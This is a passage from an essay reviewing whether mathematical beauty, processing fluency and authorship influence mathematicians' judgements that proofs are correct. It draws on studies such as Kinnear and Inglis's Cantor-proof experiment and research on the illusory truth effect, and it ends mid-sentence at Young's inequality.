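G. H. Hardy wrote that he was interested in mathematics "only as a creative art". Rieger thinks we should take such remarks literally unless there is a good reason not to, since so many mathematicians make them without irony. Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024), in *Reflecting on beauty*, object that the opposing view implies that mathematicians are too incompetent to tell their aesthetic judgements from their judgements about knowledge. This objection isn't very strong, because people are often wrong about why they like something.

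A better argument is that mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, so they must want something besides truth. They may want beauty, but Rieger acknowledges that they may also want a proof that explains why the theorem holds, which is close to what Rota had in mind.

The neuroscientist Semir Zeki and colleagues, including Michael Atiyah, looked for evidence in the brain in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (2014). In this study, mentioned earlier, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations twice, the second time while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers focused on a small region of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, because earlier studies had found it active when people experienced beauty in paintings and music. It was also active when the mathematicians saw equations they found beautiful.

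Rieger calls this suggestive but not conclusive. The main difficulty is that the same region responds to pleasure and reward in general. The mathematicians also reported pleasure, satisfaction or happiness at the equations they rated beautiful. Todd points out that we therefore can't tell from the scans whether they were experiencing beauty or the satisfaction of understanding. The study also used equations, so it provides no direct evidence about how people respond to a step-by-step argument.

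### Beauty as doing a job well

In *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs*, Dutilh Novaes doubts that philosophical argument, mathematicians' remarks about their own usage, or surveys like the adjective study are enough to settle the dispute. Some mathematicians may use "beautiful" literally, while others use it to mean that a proof is enlightening. She proposes to reconcile the two sides with functional beauty, the beauty a bridge or tool can have because it serves its purpose well. One purpose of a proof is to explain its theorem, so a proof could be beautiful because it explains well, even though "beautiful" and "explanatory" mean different things.

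The philosopher Marc Lange, whose account Blåsjö discusses, thinks a proof explains a theorem when it uses the feature that makes the theorem striking, such as a symmetry, and that this also makes the proof beautiful. Gauss's way of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 seems to fit, because his pairs all have the same total. Adding the numbers one at a time gives the same answer but doesn't show us why.

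Todd later argued that mathematicians have feelings that are both aesthetic and epistemic, meaning that they concern knowledge or understanding. He thinks these are varieties of a feeling that things fit together. One of his examples, taken from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is the proof that 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one square of each colour. The idea of looking at the colours is unexpected but seems natural once you have seen it.

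Such feelings can also mislead. Todd gives the example of a well-known "proof" that 1 = 2. In one version, we start with a = b and multiply both sides by a to get a² = ab. Subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors as

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

Cancelling a − b from both sides of (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. The mistake is dividing by a − b, which is zero. But each line looks like routine algebra, and a reader can feel that she has understood all of it.

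### What the views imply about correctness

If Rota is right, a reader who finds a proof beautiful has probably understood it, so she is more likely to notice mistakes. But its beauty to her would be only indirect evidence that the proof is valid, because Rota distinguished being enlightened by a proof from checking its logic.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill ties beauty more closely to validity. He argues that we admire a proof only for its success in establishing its conclusion, or for features that make success likely, so an invalid proof could not be elegant. Rieger offers a possible counterexample, Leonhard Euler's original proof that

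1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

Euler knew that sin(x)/x equals 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − … and is zero when x is ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0, we can write it as a product with one factor for each of its zeros. Euler treated the infinite series in the same way:

sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² term with coefficient −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). The x² coefficient on the left-hand side is −1/6. The two must be equal, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

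Euler's answer is correct, but he lacked a justification for the step from polynomials to an infinite series. For example, multiplying sin(x)/x by eˣ produces a different function with the same zeros and the same value at x = 0. Mathematicians can fill the gap with later results about infinite products. Rieger thinks validity is roughly a requirement for beauty, but a proof that is, strictly speaking, invalid might still contain ideas that make it beautiful.

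Even if Zangwill were right, a reader who doesn't yet know whether a proof is valid couldn't use its beauty to find out. She would know only that it seems beautiful, and she might have to withdraw that judgement if she found an error.

If mathematicians mean "beautiful" literally, beauty needn't be connected with correctness, so we would need evidence of a connection. Functional beauty suggests a looser connection than Zangwill's, because an argument can explain a good deal and still have a gap. Jevtić and colleagues expect beauty to be a sign of truth, and borrow a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful is giving an opinion, but one based on long experience of which horses win. If mathematical beauty is similar, an experienced mathematician's impression should be a better guide to truth than a student's.

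### An experiment with Cantor's diagonal proof

Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, tested whether people who understand a proof better also rate it higher aesthetically. They used Georg Cantor's proof that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every number between 0 and 1. Many people consider it a model of mathematical beauty, and it introduces an idea that applies well beyond this theorem, so it should be able to enlighten readers in Rota's sense.

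Suppose someone claims to have a complete list that begins like this:

1st: 0.1415…

2nd: 0.7182…

3rd: 0.5555…

4th: 0.3330…

Cantor's method produces a number that is missing from the list. Its first digit depends on the first digit of the first number, its second digit on the second digit of the second number, and so on down the diagonal. Wherever the diagonal digit is 5, the new digit is 3, and otherwise it is 5. Here the diagonal digits are 1, 1, 5 and 0, so the new number begins 0.5535. It differs from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second number in the second place, and so on for every number on the list. The list is therefore incomplete, and the same method works on any other list.

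Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5000… and 0.4999…, so the proof doesn't use forms that end in an infinite string of 9s. Because the new number contains only 3s and 5s, it has just one form, and a single different digit is enough to make it a different number.

The researchers invited all 454 students on a second-year pure mathematics course at a British university to take part online, in the week when the course introduced uncountable sets. Of the 166 who agreed, 146 answered enough questions for the analysis. They read the proof, rated it with the 20-adjective scale, and then reported how well they had understood it, from "did not understand at all" to "understood very well". More than half (79) chose "vaguely understood".

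The students also took a 12-question multiple-choice test, on which they averaged 5.76. The questions covered definitions, individual steps and how to apply the proof's ideas to new examples. The students then had to summarise the proof in 40 words or fewer. Ten PhD students scored the summaries by comparative judgement, making 1,060 choices between pairs. Another 41 students wrote nothing and received the score for a blank summary, which was also calculated from the judges' choices. The results were much the same without these students.

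| Measure of understanding | Correlation with aesthetic rating | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| Comprehension test | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| Judged summary | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 |

Students tended to give the proof a higher aesthetic rating if they thought they had understood it, but not if they performed better. In a model that included all three measures, each step up the four-level scale of self-reported understanding went with an aesthetic rating about 1.15 points higher, on a scale from 4 to 20. The three measures together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

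Poor tests alone don't explain the low correlations. Comprehension test scores correlated at 0.62 with summary scores and at 0.57 with students' overall course results. Students who did better on the test and the summary also rated the proof as more precise, and were less likely to call it careless or shallow. But in the combined model only self-reported understanding predicted ratings of precision, so it isn't clear that performance had a separate connection with those ratings, or that precision is a better sign of understanding than beauty.

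### What this means for checking proofs

A person checking a proof usually has to judge for herself, without a test, whether she understands it well enough to accept it. In this experiment, students' reports of their own understanding correlated at 0.48 with their test scores, so those reports were somewhat reliable. Their sense of beauty was a much weaker guide. If beauty were connected to test scores only through felt understanding, we would expect a correlation of about 0.12 (0.24 × 0.48), which is too low to be of much use to a checker.

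A student could find Cantor's proof striking, feel that she understood it, and then do badly on questions about it. If a referee reacted to a new proof this way, its beauty might reassure her when she should go back and check a step.

Inglis (2026), in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don’t completely understand it)*, suggests that a pleasing proof may make readers feel they understand it, whether or not they do. Students rated the proof's qualities before their own understanding, which is compatible with this explanation. But feeling that they understood the proof could also have made it more pleasing to them. Kinnear and Inglis add that students who like set theory might rate both the proof and their understanding highly, and an argument that is easy to read might seem both clear and attractive.

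The researchers also consider whether Rota's theory could be saved by supposing that people call a proof beautiful when they think it has enlightened them, even if they are mistaken. They find this unlikely because students who reported the highest level of understanding still gave aesthetic ratings from 9 to 18. The students were clearly rating more than how well they felt they understood the proof, though a four-level scale is too coarse to capture every difference in how enlightened they felt.

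### Objections to the experiment

The experiment used only one proof, Cantor's, but Kinnear and Inglis reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. This is a fair answer to the claim that beauty always reflects understanding, but beauty and understanding could still go together for most proofs. Cantor's proof may also be unusual, because some people resist its conclusion. Cantor's contemporary Leopold Kronecker was hostile to his work, and the logician Wilfrid Hodges has described reviewing several attempted refutations of the proof.

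The participants were students, whereas Rota was writing about mathematicians. Most were new to the subject and may have known too little to see how the theorem fits into the rest of mathematics. They may also use the adjectives differently from mathematicians. Students in Sangwin and Kinnear's (2024) study gave similar answers when asked about a proof's rigour and about the insight it provided. Repeating the experiment with researchers would require a harder proof, since nearly all of them would understand Cantor's.

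A more serious objection is that the tests may have missed enlightenment. On six of the 12 questions, students had to use the proof's ideas in new settings, which comes closest to what Rota meant. Scores on these six correlated with aesthetic ratings at 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.29. That interval includes zero, but also a correlation as strong as the one between aesthetic ratings and self-reported understanding. The summaries don't help much, because a student with 40 words to describe one proof has little reason to mention how it bears on other mathematics. Inglis's statement that actual understanding is "unrelated" to finding the proof beautiful is therefore too strong, although a close relationship looks unlikely for these students and this proof.

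The aesthetic scale also leaves out "beautiful", as it did in the studies of Kelly's proof.

Finally, the students were told that the theorem was true and the proof contained no mistakes, so they never had to decide whether to accept it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether beauty makes people more willing to accept a proof. The link between beauty and understanding may also be stronger than the experiment found when a proof's validity is in doubt. A reader who understood an invalid proof well enough to find the error might stop thinking it beautiful, while one who missed the error could go on admiring it.

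## Why does an argument that is easy to process seem more likely to be true?

Psychologists who study processing fluency think people treat how easily they take something in as information about the thing itself, including whether it is true. This may explain why a proof can please readers who have not fully understood it. Most of the evidence comes from people without mathematical training judging short statements or simple patterns, so it applies to proofs only indirectly.

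### From ease to beauty or truth

*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. An object may be easier to process, for example, because it is symmetrical, stands out clearly from its background, resembles a typical example of its kind, or has been seen before. People feel this ease as mildly pleasant, usually without noticing where it comes from, and take the feeling as a response to whatever question they are considering. Ease of processing can therefore make a pattern seem more beautiful or a statement seem more likely to be true, depending on which they are asked to judge.

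Clear notation and a familiar method might, by making a proof easier to process, make a reader more likely both to find it beautiful and to accept it. Neither judgement would have to cause the other, so a correlation between them would not show that finding a proof beautiful leads readers to accept it.

The evidence that ease is pleasant is mixed. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) placed electrodes on people's faces and found slightly more activity in the muscle used for smiling when pictures were easier to process. But in Bertamini, Makin and Pecchinenda (2013), *Testing Whether and When Abstract Symmetric Patterns Produce Affective Responses*, symmetry did not please people automatically. Participants saw a pattern briefly and then classified a word as positive or negative. If regular patterns are pleasant, positive words should be easier to classify after them. Across seven experiments, this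 happened only when participants also had to report whether the pattern was regular. In *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes*, symmetry made abstract patterns more beautiful to viewers but landscapes less so.

The type of ease may matter too. In *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) found that how easy something was to see affected judgements of beauty more than judgements of truth, while how easy it was to understand affected judgements of truth more. If proofs work the same way, good typesetting would mostly make a proof look nicer, and clear exposition would do more to make it convincing.

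### Clear type and repeated statements

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the others true at about chance level, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) later found that legibility mattered mainly when a statement was easier or harder to read than the ones before it. A legible typeface might therefore do little to make a paper more convincing if the whole paper is equally legible.

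Psychologists have studied repetition far more than legibility. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge how valid true and false statements were, including the false statement "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". The participants judged more statements two and four weeks later, some repeated and some new. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, they rated the repeated statements as more valid, including the false ones. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect.

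Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with a total of 31,184 participants and estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. Many papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, and different ways of filling the gaps gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. An earlier review found that 96 per cent of studies of the effect reported a significant result, which is suspiciously high for an effect of this size. Small studies with weak or negative results also seemed to be missing from the literature, but the estimate of 0.37 corrects for this.

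TED, an open database of truth-effect experiments, gives a larger figure of 0.70, but it only includes studies whose detailed data are public, and its curators warn that this sample is biased. In 14 of its experiments, people answered "true" or "false", and the model fitted to their answers implies that a typical participant calls a typical new statement true about 50 per cent of the time and a repeated one about 65 per cent. The effect varies a lot between people, with an average of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.72 on the model's scale. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of people are less likely to believe a statement when it is repeated.

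The size of the effect also depends on the material and on what people do when they first see it.

| Studies in the meta-analysis | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| First exposure: passive reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
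| First exposure: an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| First exposure: judging whether it is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

Repetition raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, and the table shows no statistically significant difference between the two amounts. So repetition mostly makes people more willing to answer "true" (a response bias) and does little to help them tell true statements from false ones.

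The last row of the table, which matters most for proofs, shows that the effect nearly disappears when people judge a statement's truth the first time they see it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same for advertising claims, whether or not people had been seeing a lot of advertising. A referee is asked about correctness from the start, so repetition should influence her less than someone who hears a claim in passing. But most of the mathematicians in Mejia-Ramos and Weber's survey read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. Someone who has heard a lemma in several talks without asking whether it is true is more like people who read statements without judging them. The benefit of judging a statement at first sight may also be brief, since Ye and colleagues cite experiments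 in which it faded after about two days.

Studies of this effect usually use trivia that participants can't check, but the effect persists when people have the relevant knowledge or are paid to be accurate, and it varies little with cognitive ability. However, repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, so a mathematician who hears an absurd theorem many times probably won't start believing it.

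### Is ease really the cause?

Repetition might increase belief for reasons other than ease. According to the referential theory, people judge a statement partly by how well its concepts fit together in memory, and repetition strengthens the links between those concepts. The two explanations are compatible, and the meta-analysis does not distinguish between them, but they have different implications for proofs. If only coherence in memory matters, seeing a lemma used repeatedly could make it more believable, but printing it more clearly should make no difference. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated statements is a sensible response to sources that are usually right.

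*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to investigate what happens while people decide. The researchers fitted a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence:

x(t) = x₀ + vt + random noise

The person answers "true" if the accumulated evidence reaches an upper boundary and "false" if it reaches a lower one. The starting point x₀ represents her leaning before she considers the evidence, and the drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up. In the second experiment, 81 participants judged one-word answers to questions, some of which they had seen before. They read the repeated questions faster, which fits the fluency account. When the researchers modelled only the time spent on the answer, repetition moved the starting point towards "true" but left the drift rate unchanged. When they included reading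 time, repetition also affected the drift rate. Some of the effect seems to come from a leaning towards "true" and some from taking in the statement itself. Both make people more likely to accept a false statement.

The evidence for other cues is weaker than the evidence for repetition. Earlier research had suggested that concretely worded statements seem truer than abstract ones. In a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried to replicate and extend this finding in two experiments, but neither produced an effect larger than the smallest one she had considered worth detecting. Mathematicians are often advised to write in a similarly concrete way, so these results are a reason not to assume that every improvement in style makes an argument more convincing.

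### Sums made of dots

*The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) reports the experiments closest to mathematics. Rolf Reber, who had helped develop the fluency account, wanted to know whether it could explain why mathematicians have said that beauty points to truth. The participants were students without special training in mathematics.

Participants saw additions with patterns of dots instead of numerals. A correct addition might show patterns of 12 and 21 dots, followed by a pattern of 33 dots as their sum. An incorrect one might show the same two patterns followed by 27 dots. In some additions all the patterns were symmetrical, and in others they were not. Participants had to decide quickly whether each sum was correct, without time to count the dots.

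In both experiments, participants accepted sums with symmetrical patterns more often than sums with asymmetrical ones, whether or not the sums were correct.

The result for incorrect sums is crucial because better estimation can't explain it. Symmetry may have helped participants a little in estimating the number of dots, since it is easier to take in half a pattern and double it. But better estimates would have led them to accept more of the correct sums and reject more of the incorrect ones, and they accepted more of both. They were more lenient towards symmetrical sums, which again is a response bias.

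Other researchers have found that symmetrical patterns seem to have slightly fewer dots than random ones. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the effect should largely cancel out if the addends and the sum are all symmetrical. If every pattern seems to have 10 per cent fewer dots, 12 + 21 = 33 becomes 10.8 + 18.9 = 29.7, which still adds up. An incorrect sum would still be wrong by the same proportion.

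Reber and colleagues found that symmetry affected judgements of correctness. Their experiments don't show that it did so through a pleasant feeling of ease, because they varied the symmetry and not the feeling. Participants may just have thought that tidy patterns were more likely to come from someone who had got the sum right.

Visual form can also affect how accurately people judge mathematics. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked people whether algebraic equations were valid, and varied the layout in ways that had no mathematical meaning. In 2+3 × 4, for example, the spacing suggests adding first, which gives 20, but the correct order is to multiply first, which gives 14. In all four experiments, people were most accurate when the visual grouping matched the mathematical one. The benefit was larger for equations whose validity depended on the order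 of operations. So a clear layout can help a reader catch errors if it follows the structure of the argument. The symmetry of the dots, by contrast, gave participants no information about the sum.

### From a quick sum to a long proof

A student who has only a moment to judge a sum of dots can do little more than guess, so a vague feeling can easily influence her answer. A referee has hours, and can return to a doubtful step, try an example or ask the author to explain it. She also knows much more about her subject than the students needed to know about dots. We should therefore expect ease of reading to affect her final verdict less than symmetry affected the students' answers.

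A mathematician reading a proof makes some decisions quickly, including which passages to check closely. Ease of reading could affect these decisions more than it affects her final verdict.

Even small effects could add up over a long proof. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 100-step proof, pleasant prose raised the reader's confidence in each step from 99 to 99.5 per cent. Her confidence in the whole proof would rise from about 37 to about 61 per cent, although the mathematics hadn't changed. These numbers are invented, and no experiment on dots or trivia can show whether a mathematician's confidence shifts in this way.

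### Sudden insight

Sometimes a difficult argument suddenly becomes easy because the reader sees how it works. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré described a famous case from his own research. As he stepped onto a bus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain immediately but verified the result only later. He admitted that this kind of certainty can be mistaken, and noticed that the false ideas would usually have satisfied his taste for elegance if they had been true.

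Salvi and colleagues (2016) tested how reliable the feeling of insight is in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. They gave people several types of puzzle and asked whether each solution had come suddenly or through step-by-step work. In one type, the solver sees three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and has to find a word that goes with all of them (here, "apple"). About 94 per cent of the sudden solutions to these puzzles were correct, compared with 78 per cent of the step-by-step ones.

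The puzzle results don't mean that people should trust insight over careful work. The puzzles had time limits, and someone working step by step can offer a half-finished guess when time is running out, whereas a sudden solution tends to arrive complete or not at all. Some of the gap in accuracy between the two may therefore reflect guessing under pressure, which is less of a problem for someone reading a proof at her own pace. A puzzle answer such as "apple" is also easy to check against the three given words, while a mathematician who suddenly sees the idea behind a proof may still need weeks to check the details.

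In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed that a feeling of insight can make an unrelated claim seem truer. They gave 300 participants factual claims with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", and asked them to unscramble the word and then rate how true the claim was. Finding the word "lithium" tells you what the claim is, but gives you no reason to believe it. Participants still rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even when the claims were false. The effect was especially strong when they reported an "aha" moment, at about 0.63 standard deviations.

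That figure may overstate how much the feeling itself contributes. A person who already half-believes a claim may unscramble the word more easily, and would have rated the claim as more true anyway. But if the feeling does carry over in this way, a reader who has finally understood a difficult step might accept the next one too readily, particularly if the author introduces it with "it is easy to see that".

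Together, the two studies suggest that insight is moderately good evidence about the problem a person has just solved, but poor evidence about anything else. This distinction is hard to apply to a proof, because understanding the main idea feels like progress on the whole argument, even though the idea may be right while a lemma it depends on is false.

### Do people correct for ease?

People can discount ease if they realise that it has an irrelevant source. Oppenheimer (2004) asked people how common various American surnames were. They judged famous surnames such as Bush to be less common than other surnames that were about equally frequent, even though famous surnames come to mind easily and so might be expected to seem more common. They seem to have realised that the names were familiar because of famous people, and corrected too far. A mathematician who knows that an author writes unusually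 well might similarly discount how easy the paper is to read.

It is less clear that warning people helps. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the truth effect was 0.34 standard deviations when experimenters warned people before the first exposure that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they didn't. The difference wasn't significant after the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. But they knew whether there had been such a warning for only 204 of the 366 results and estimated the rest statistically, so they could have missed a real benefit. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) concluded from their own experiments that warnings reduce the effect of repetition by making people more sceptical when they first read a statement.

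In their experiments, participants also rated unknown statements as more credible when the other statements were blatantly true than when they were blatantly false, whether or not the unknown statements were repeated. A false step in a proof often sits among many obviously correct ones, which might similarly make it seem more credible to a mathematician, although a run of correct steps is also some evidence that the author is careful.

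When experimenters taught participants to associate ease of processing with falsehood, the participants judged easy statements less likely to be true than harder ones, reversing the usual effect. Mathematicians who have been misled by slick arguments may likewise become suspicious of a proof that seems too easy to follow.

### Does difficulty make people more careful?

A stronger claim is that difficulty makes people think harder, in which case an awkward proof might be checked more carefully than an easy one. The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), in which Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One problem was to find the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would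 be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Among students who read the problems in a clear font, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in a font that was hard to read.

The finding has not replicated. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer and colleagues combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect of hard-to-read fonts on how often people solved the problems. They also found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, or in different settings. The fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that people used the extra time to think more carefully. These results give editors no reason to expect that worse typesetting would help readers catch errors.

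The font experiments give no reason to think that referees are wrong to pay attention to the signs that make them suspicious, such as a sudden change in the level of detail. Those signs point to particular places in a proof. Hard-to-read type is only one kind of difficulty, and it doesn't indicate where a mistake might be.

There is better evidence that ease discourages people from reconsidering an answer. Thompson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, had people give the first answer that came to mind on reasoning problems, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. Answers that came quickly felt more right, and people spent less time rethinking them and were less likely to change them. This is a correlation, and people were answering short problems themselves rather than checking someone else's argument. But a referee also has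 to decide when to stop thinking about a step, and she is likely to stop sooner if the step feels right.

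## Do elegance and presentation change what mathematicians accept as correct?

In the dot-pattern experiments, people making quick judgments accepted symmetrical sums more often than asymmetrical ones, whether or not the sums were correct. An experiment testing whether mathematicians treat elegant proofs similarly would have to vary elegance and validity independently and ask mathematicians whether each proof is correct. None of the experiments that Inglis and his colleagues ran on famous names, pictures and prestigious sources has this design, though several are close enough to be useful.

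### A direct test

The experimenter would need valid and flawed versions of the same proof. For example, the theorem could be that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. Both versions assume that p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are all the primes of this kind, then construct a number a that should have another such prime as a factor.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave mathematicians and students the flawed version, in which a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4. This number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and no prime on the list divides it. The next step is the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. If the list contains only 5, for example, then a = 9 = 3 × 3, and 3 leaves remainder 3.

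A valid version of the proof uses a = (2p₁p₂…pₙ)² + 1. Again, no prime on the list divides a, and by a standard theorem every odd prime factor of a number of the form x² + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. If the list contains only 5, then a = 101, which is itself a prime that leaves remainder 1.

The two versions have the same plan and almost the same length. An editor would then write a polished and a clumsy form of each. The clumsy form might use awkward notation, take detours and present facts in an odd order, but it would have to include every reason the polished form gives. Otherwise a mathematician could reject it for a gap in the reasoning rather than for its style.

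Each mathematician might judge one proof of each of eight theorems, with two proofs in each of the four forms and no time limit. She would say whether each proof was valid and how sure she was, and point to any error she found. Asking for the error would help distinguish mathematicians who found the flaw from those who rejected a flawed proof because it was badly written. The experimenter could then calculate sensitivity and response bias separately for polished and clumsy proofs.

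Suppose mathematicians accept 30 per cent of flawed proofs in clumsy form and 40 per cent in polished form. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of judgements needed in each form is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

Adding an equal number of judgements of valid proofs brings the total to about 1,400, which would take roughly 180 mathematicians judging eight proofs each. This is a rough guide, because the formula treats every judgement as independent. Inglis and his colleagues have recruited that many mathematicians for short online tasks, but it would be much harder to find 180 who would spend several hours checking proofs.

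This test would measure the effect of good writing but not of elegant ideas, because an editor who added an elegant idea to a proof would turn it into a different proof. To test the effect of elegant ideas, the experimenter would need an elegant and a plodding proof of each theorem, with errors that are equally hard to find. She could check that the errors are equally hard by telling a separate group that each proof contains one and timing how long they take to find it. Participants would also know that some of the proofs might be wrong, so the results would apply better to referees than to mathematicians reading a published paper for its ideas.

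### A famous name on an argument

The experiment with Littlewood's name, mentioned earlier, was one of three that Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) reported in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*. In each experiment, participants rated how persuaded they were by three arguments, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each argument, a random half of its readers saw who had written it.

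Timothy Gowers argued for the unproved conjecture that a million sevens occur in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. The digits seem to behave like random ones, and any string of digits should eventually turn up in an endless random sequence. Gowers said that this was not a proof.

Littlewood's argument was a graph, and he wrote that it was the only proof needed. The theorem is that when we repeatedly apply a continuous, increasing function to a number between 0 and 1, the number either stays where it is or approaches a value that the function leaves unchanged. For instance, if we start from 0.5 and keep taking square roots, we get 0.707, 0.841, 0.917 and so on, approaching 1.

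The other two arguments were ordinary proofs. The first, from an undergraduate textbook, shows that the nth prime is at most 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, using the method from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The second, by George Pólya, compares the area under certain polynomial curves with the area of a triangle formed by tangents. The researchers adapted it from *Proofs from THE BOOK* but credited it only to Pólya.

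The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the source and then with it.

| Argument and source | Experiment 1 (190 mathematicians) | Experiment 2 (71) | Experiment 3 (214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens in π, Gowers | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Picture, Littlewood | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Size of the nth prime, textbook | 82.2 → 80.3 | not used | 90.4 → 83.9 |
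| Area under a curve, Pólya | not used | 78.7 → 78.7 | not used |

The famous names raised the ratings of both informal arguments in all three experiments. In the first two, some participants seemed to judge whether a journal should publish the argument, and a famous name might have changed how they understood the question. In the third, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos therefore asked how persuaded participants were that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument. The effect of Littlewood's name was smaller than before but still statistically significant.

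Neither source raised the ratings of the proofs, but the evidence is stronger for the textbook than for Pólya's name. Going by the published standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of Pólya's name extends about 16 points in either direction, which includes effects as large as that of Gowers's name. Pooling the two experiments on the textbook proof gives an interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. A substantial boost is therefore unlikely, although a textbook carries less prestige than Littlewood.

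### Reputation and remaining doubt

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name influences readers only if they still have doubts after reading the argument. Mathematicians were unsure about Littlewood's picture, so his name could sway them, but the source of the textbook proof made no difference because they had little doubt about it.

The first experiment also included 194 undergraduates, whose responses to the picture seem to fit this model. Their average rating was 40.8 without Littlewood's name and 34.3 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 students who left comments, 13 said that a picture is not a proof, compared with only two of the 35 mathematicians who commented. Another 12 of those mathematicians discussed how easily they could turn the picture into a proof; none of the students did. Many students had apparently learned to reject pictures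 outright, so they were not in doubt about this one and had no reason to rely on Littlewood's reputation.

A simple probability calculation shows why a sensible reader might behave like this. Suppose she thinks an argument has a 36 per cent chance of being sound, and that sound arguments are twice as likely as unsound ones to come from someone like Littlewood. Learning his name doubles the odds from 36:64 to 72:64, which raises her confidence to 53 per cent. That is close to what happened with his picture in the first experiment. If she were already 99 per cent sure, her confidence would rise only to 99.5 per cent. At 79 per cent, the average rating of Pólya's proof, it would rise to 88 per cent, but the second experiment was too small to detect a change of that size. Ratings of persuasion aren't really probabilities, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact figures.

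The researchers proposed the model after seeing the results, and they inferred participants' doubt from ratings and comments instead of measuring it. They also did not test the model's prediction that a famous name will make a real proof more persuasive when the proof is very hard or the reader is short of time, as is often the case with research papers.

If elegance affects mathematicians' judgment the way a famous name does, it should matter little for a short proof they can check completely, and more for a long one that leaves them uncertain. One result from Inglis and Aberdein's experiment fits this prediction, although it concerns a proof's reputation for beauty rather than its beauty. The note saying that a short proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK* raised pure mathematicians' aesthetic ratings but did not detectably change how precise they thought the proof was.

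The authority experiments measured only persuasion and included no deliberately flawed arguments, so they don't show whether a famous name makes mathematicians more likely to accept an invalid proof.

### Putting a picture into words

A companion paper by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, comes closer to varying presentation alone. The argument in question was for Young's inequality. If φ and ψ are continuous, increasing functions that start at zero and undo each other, then for any a and b that are not negative,

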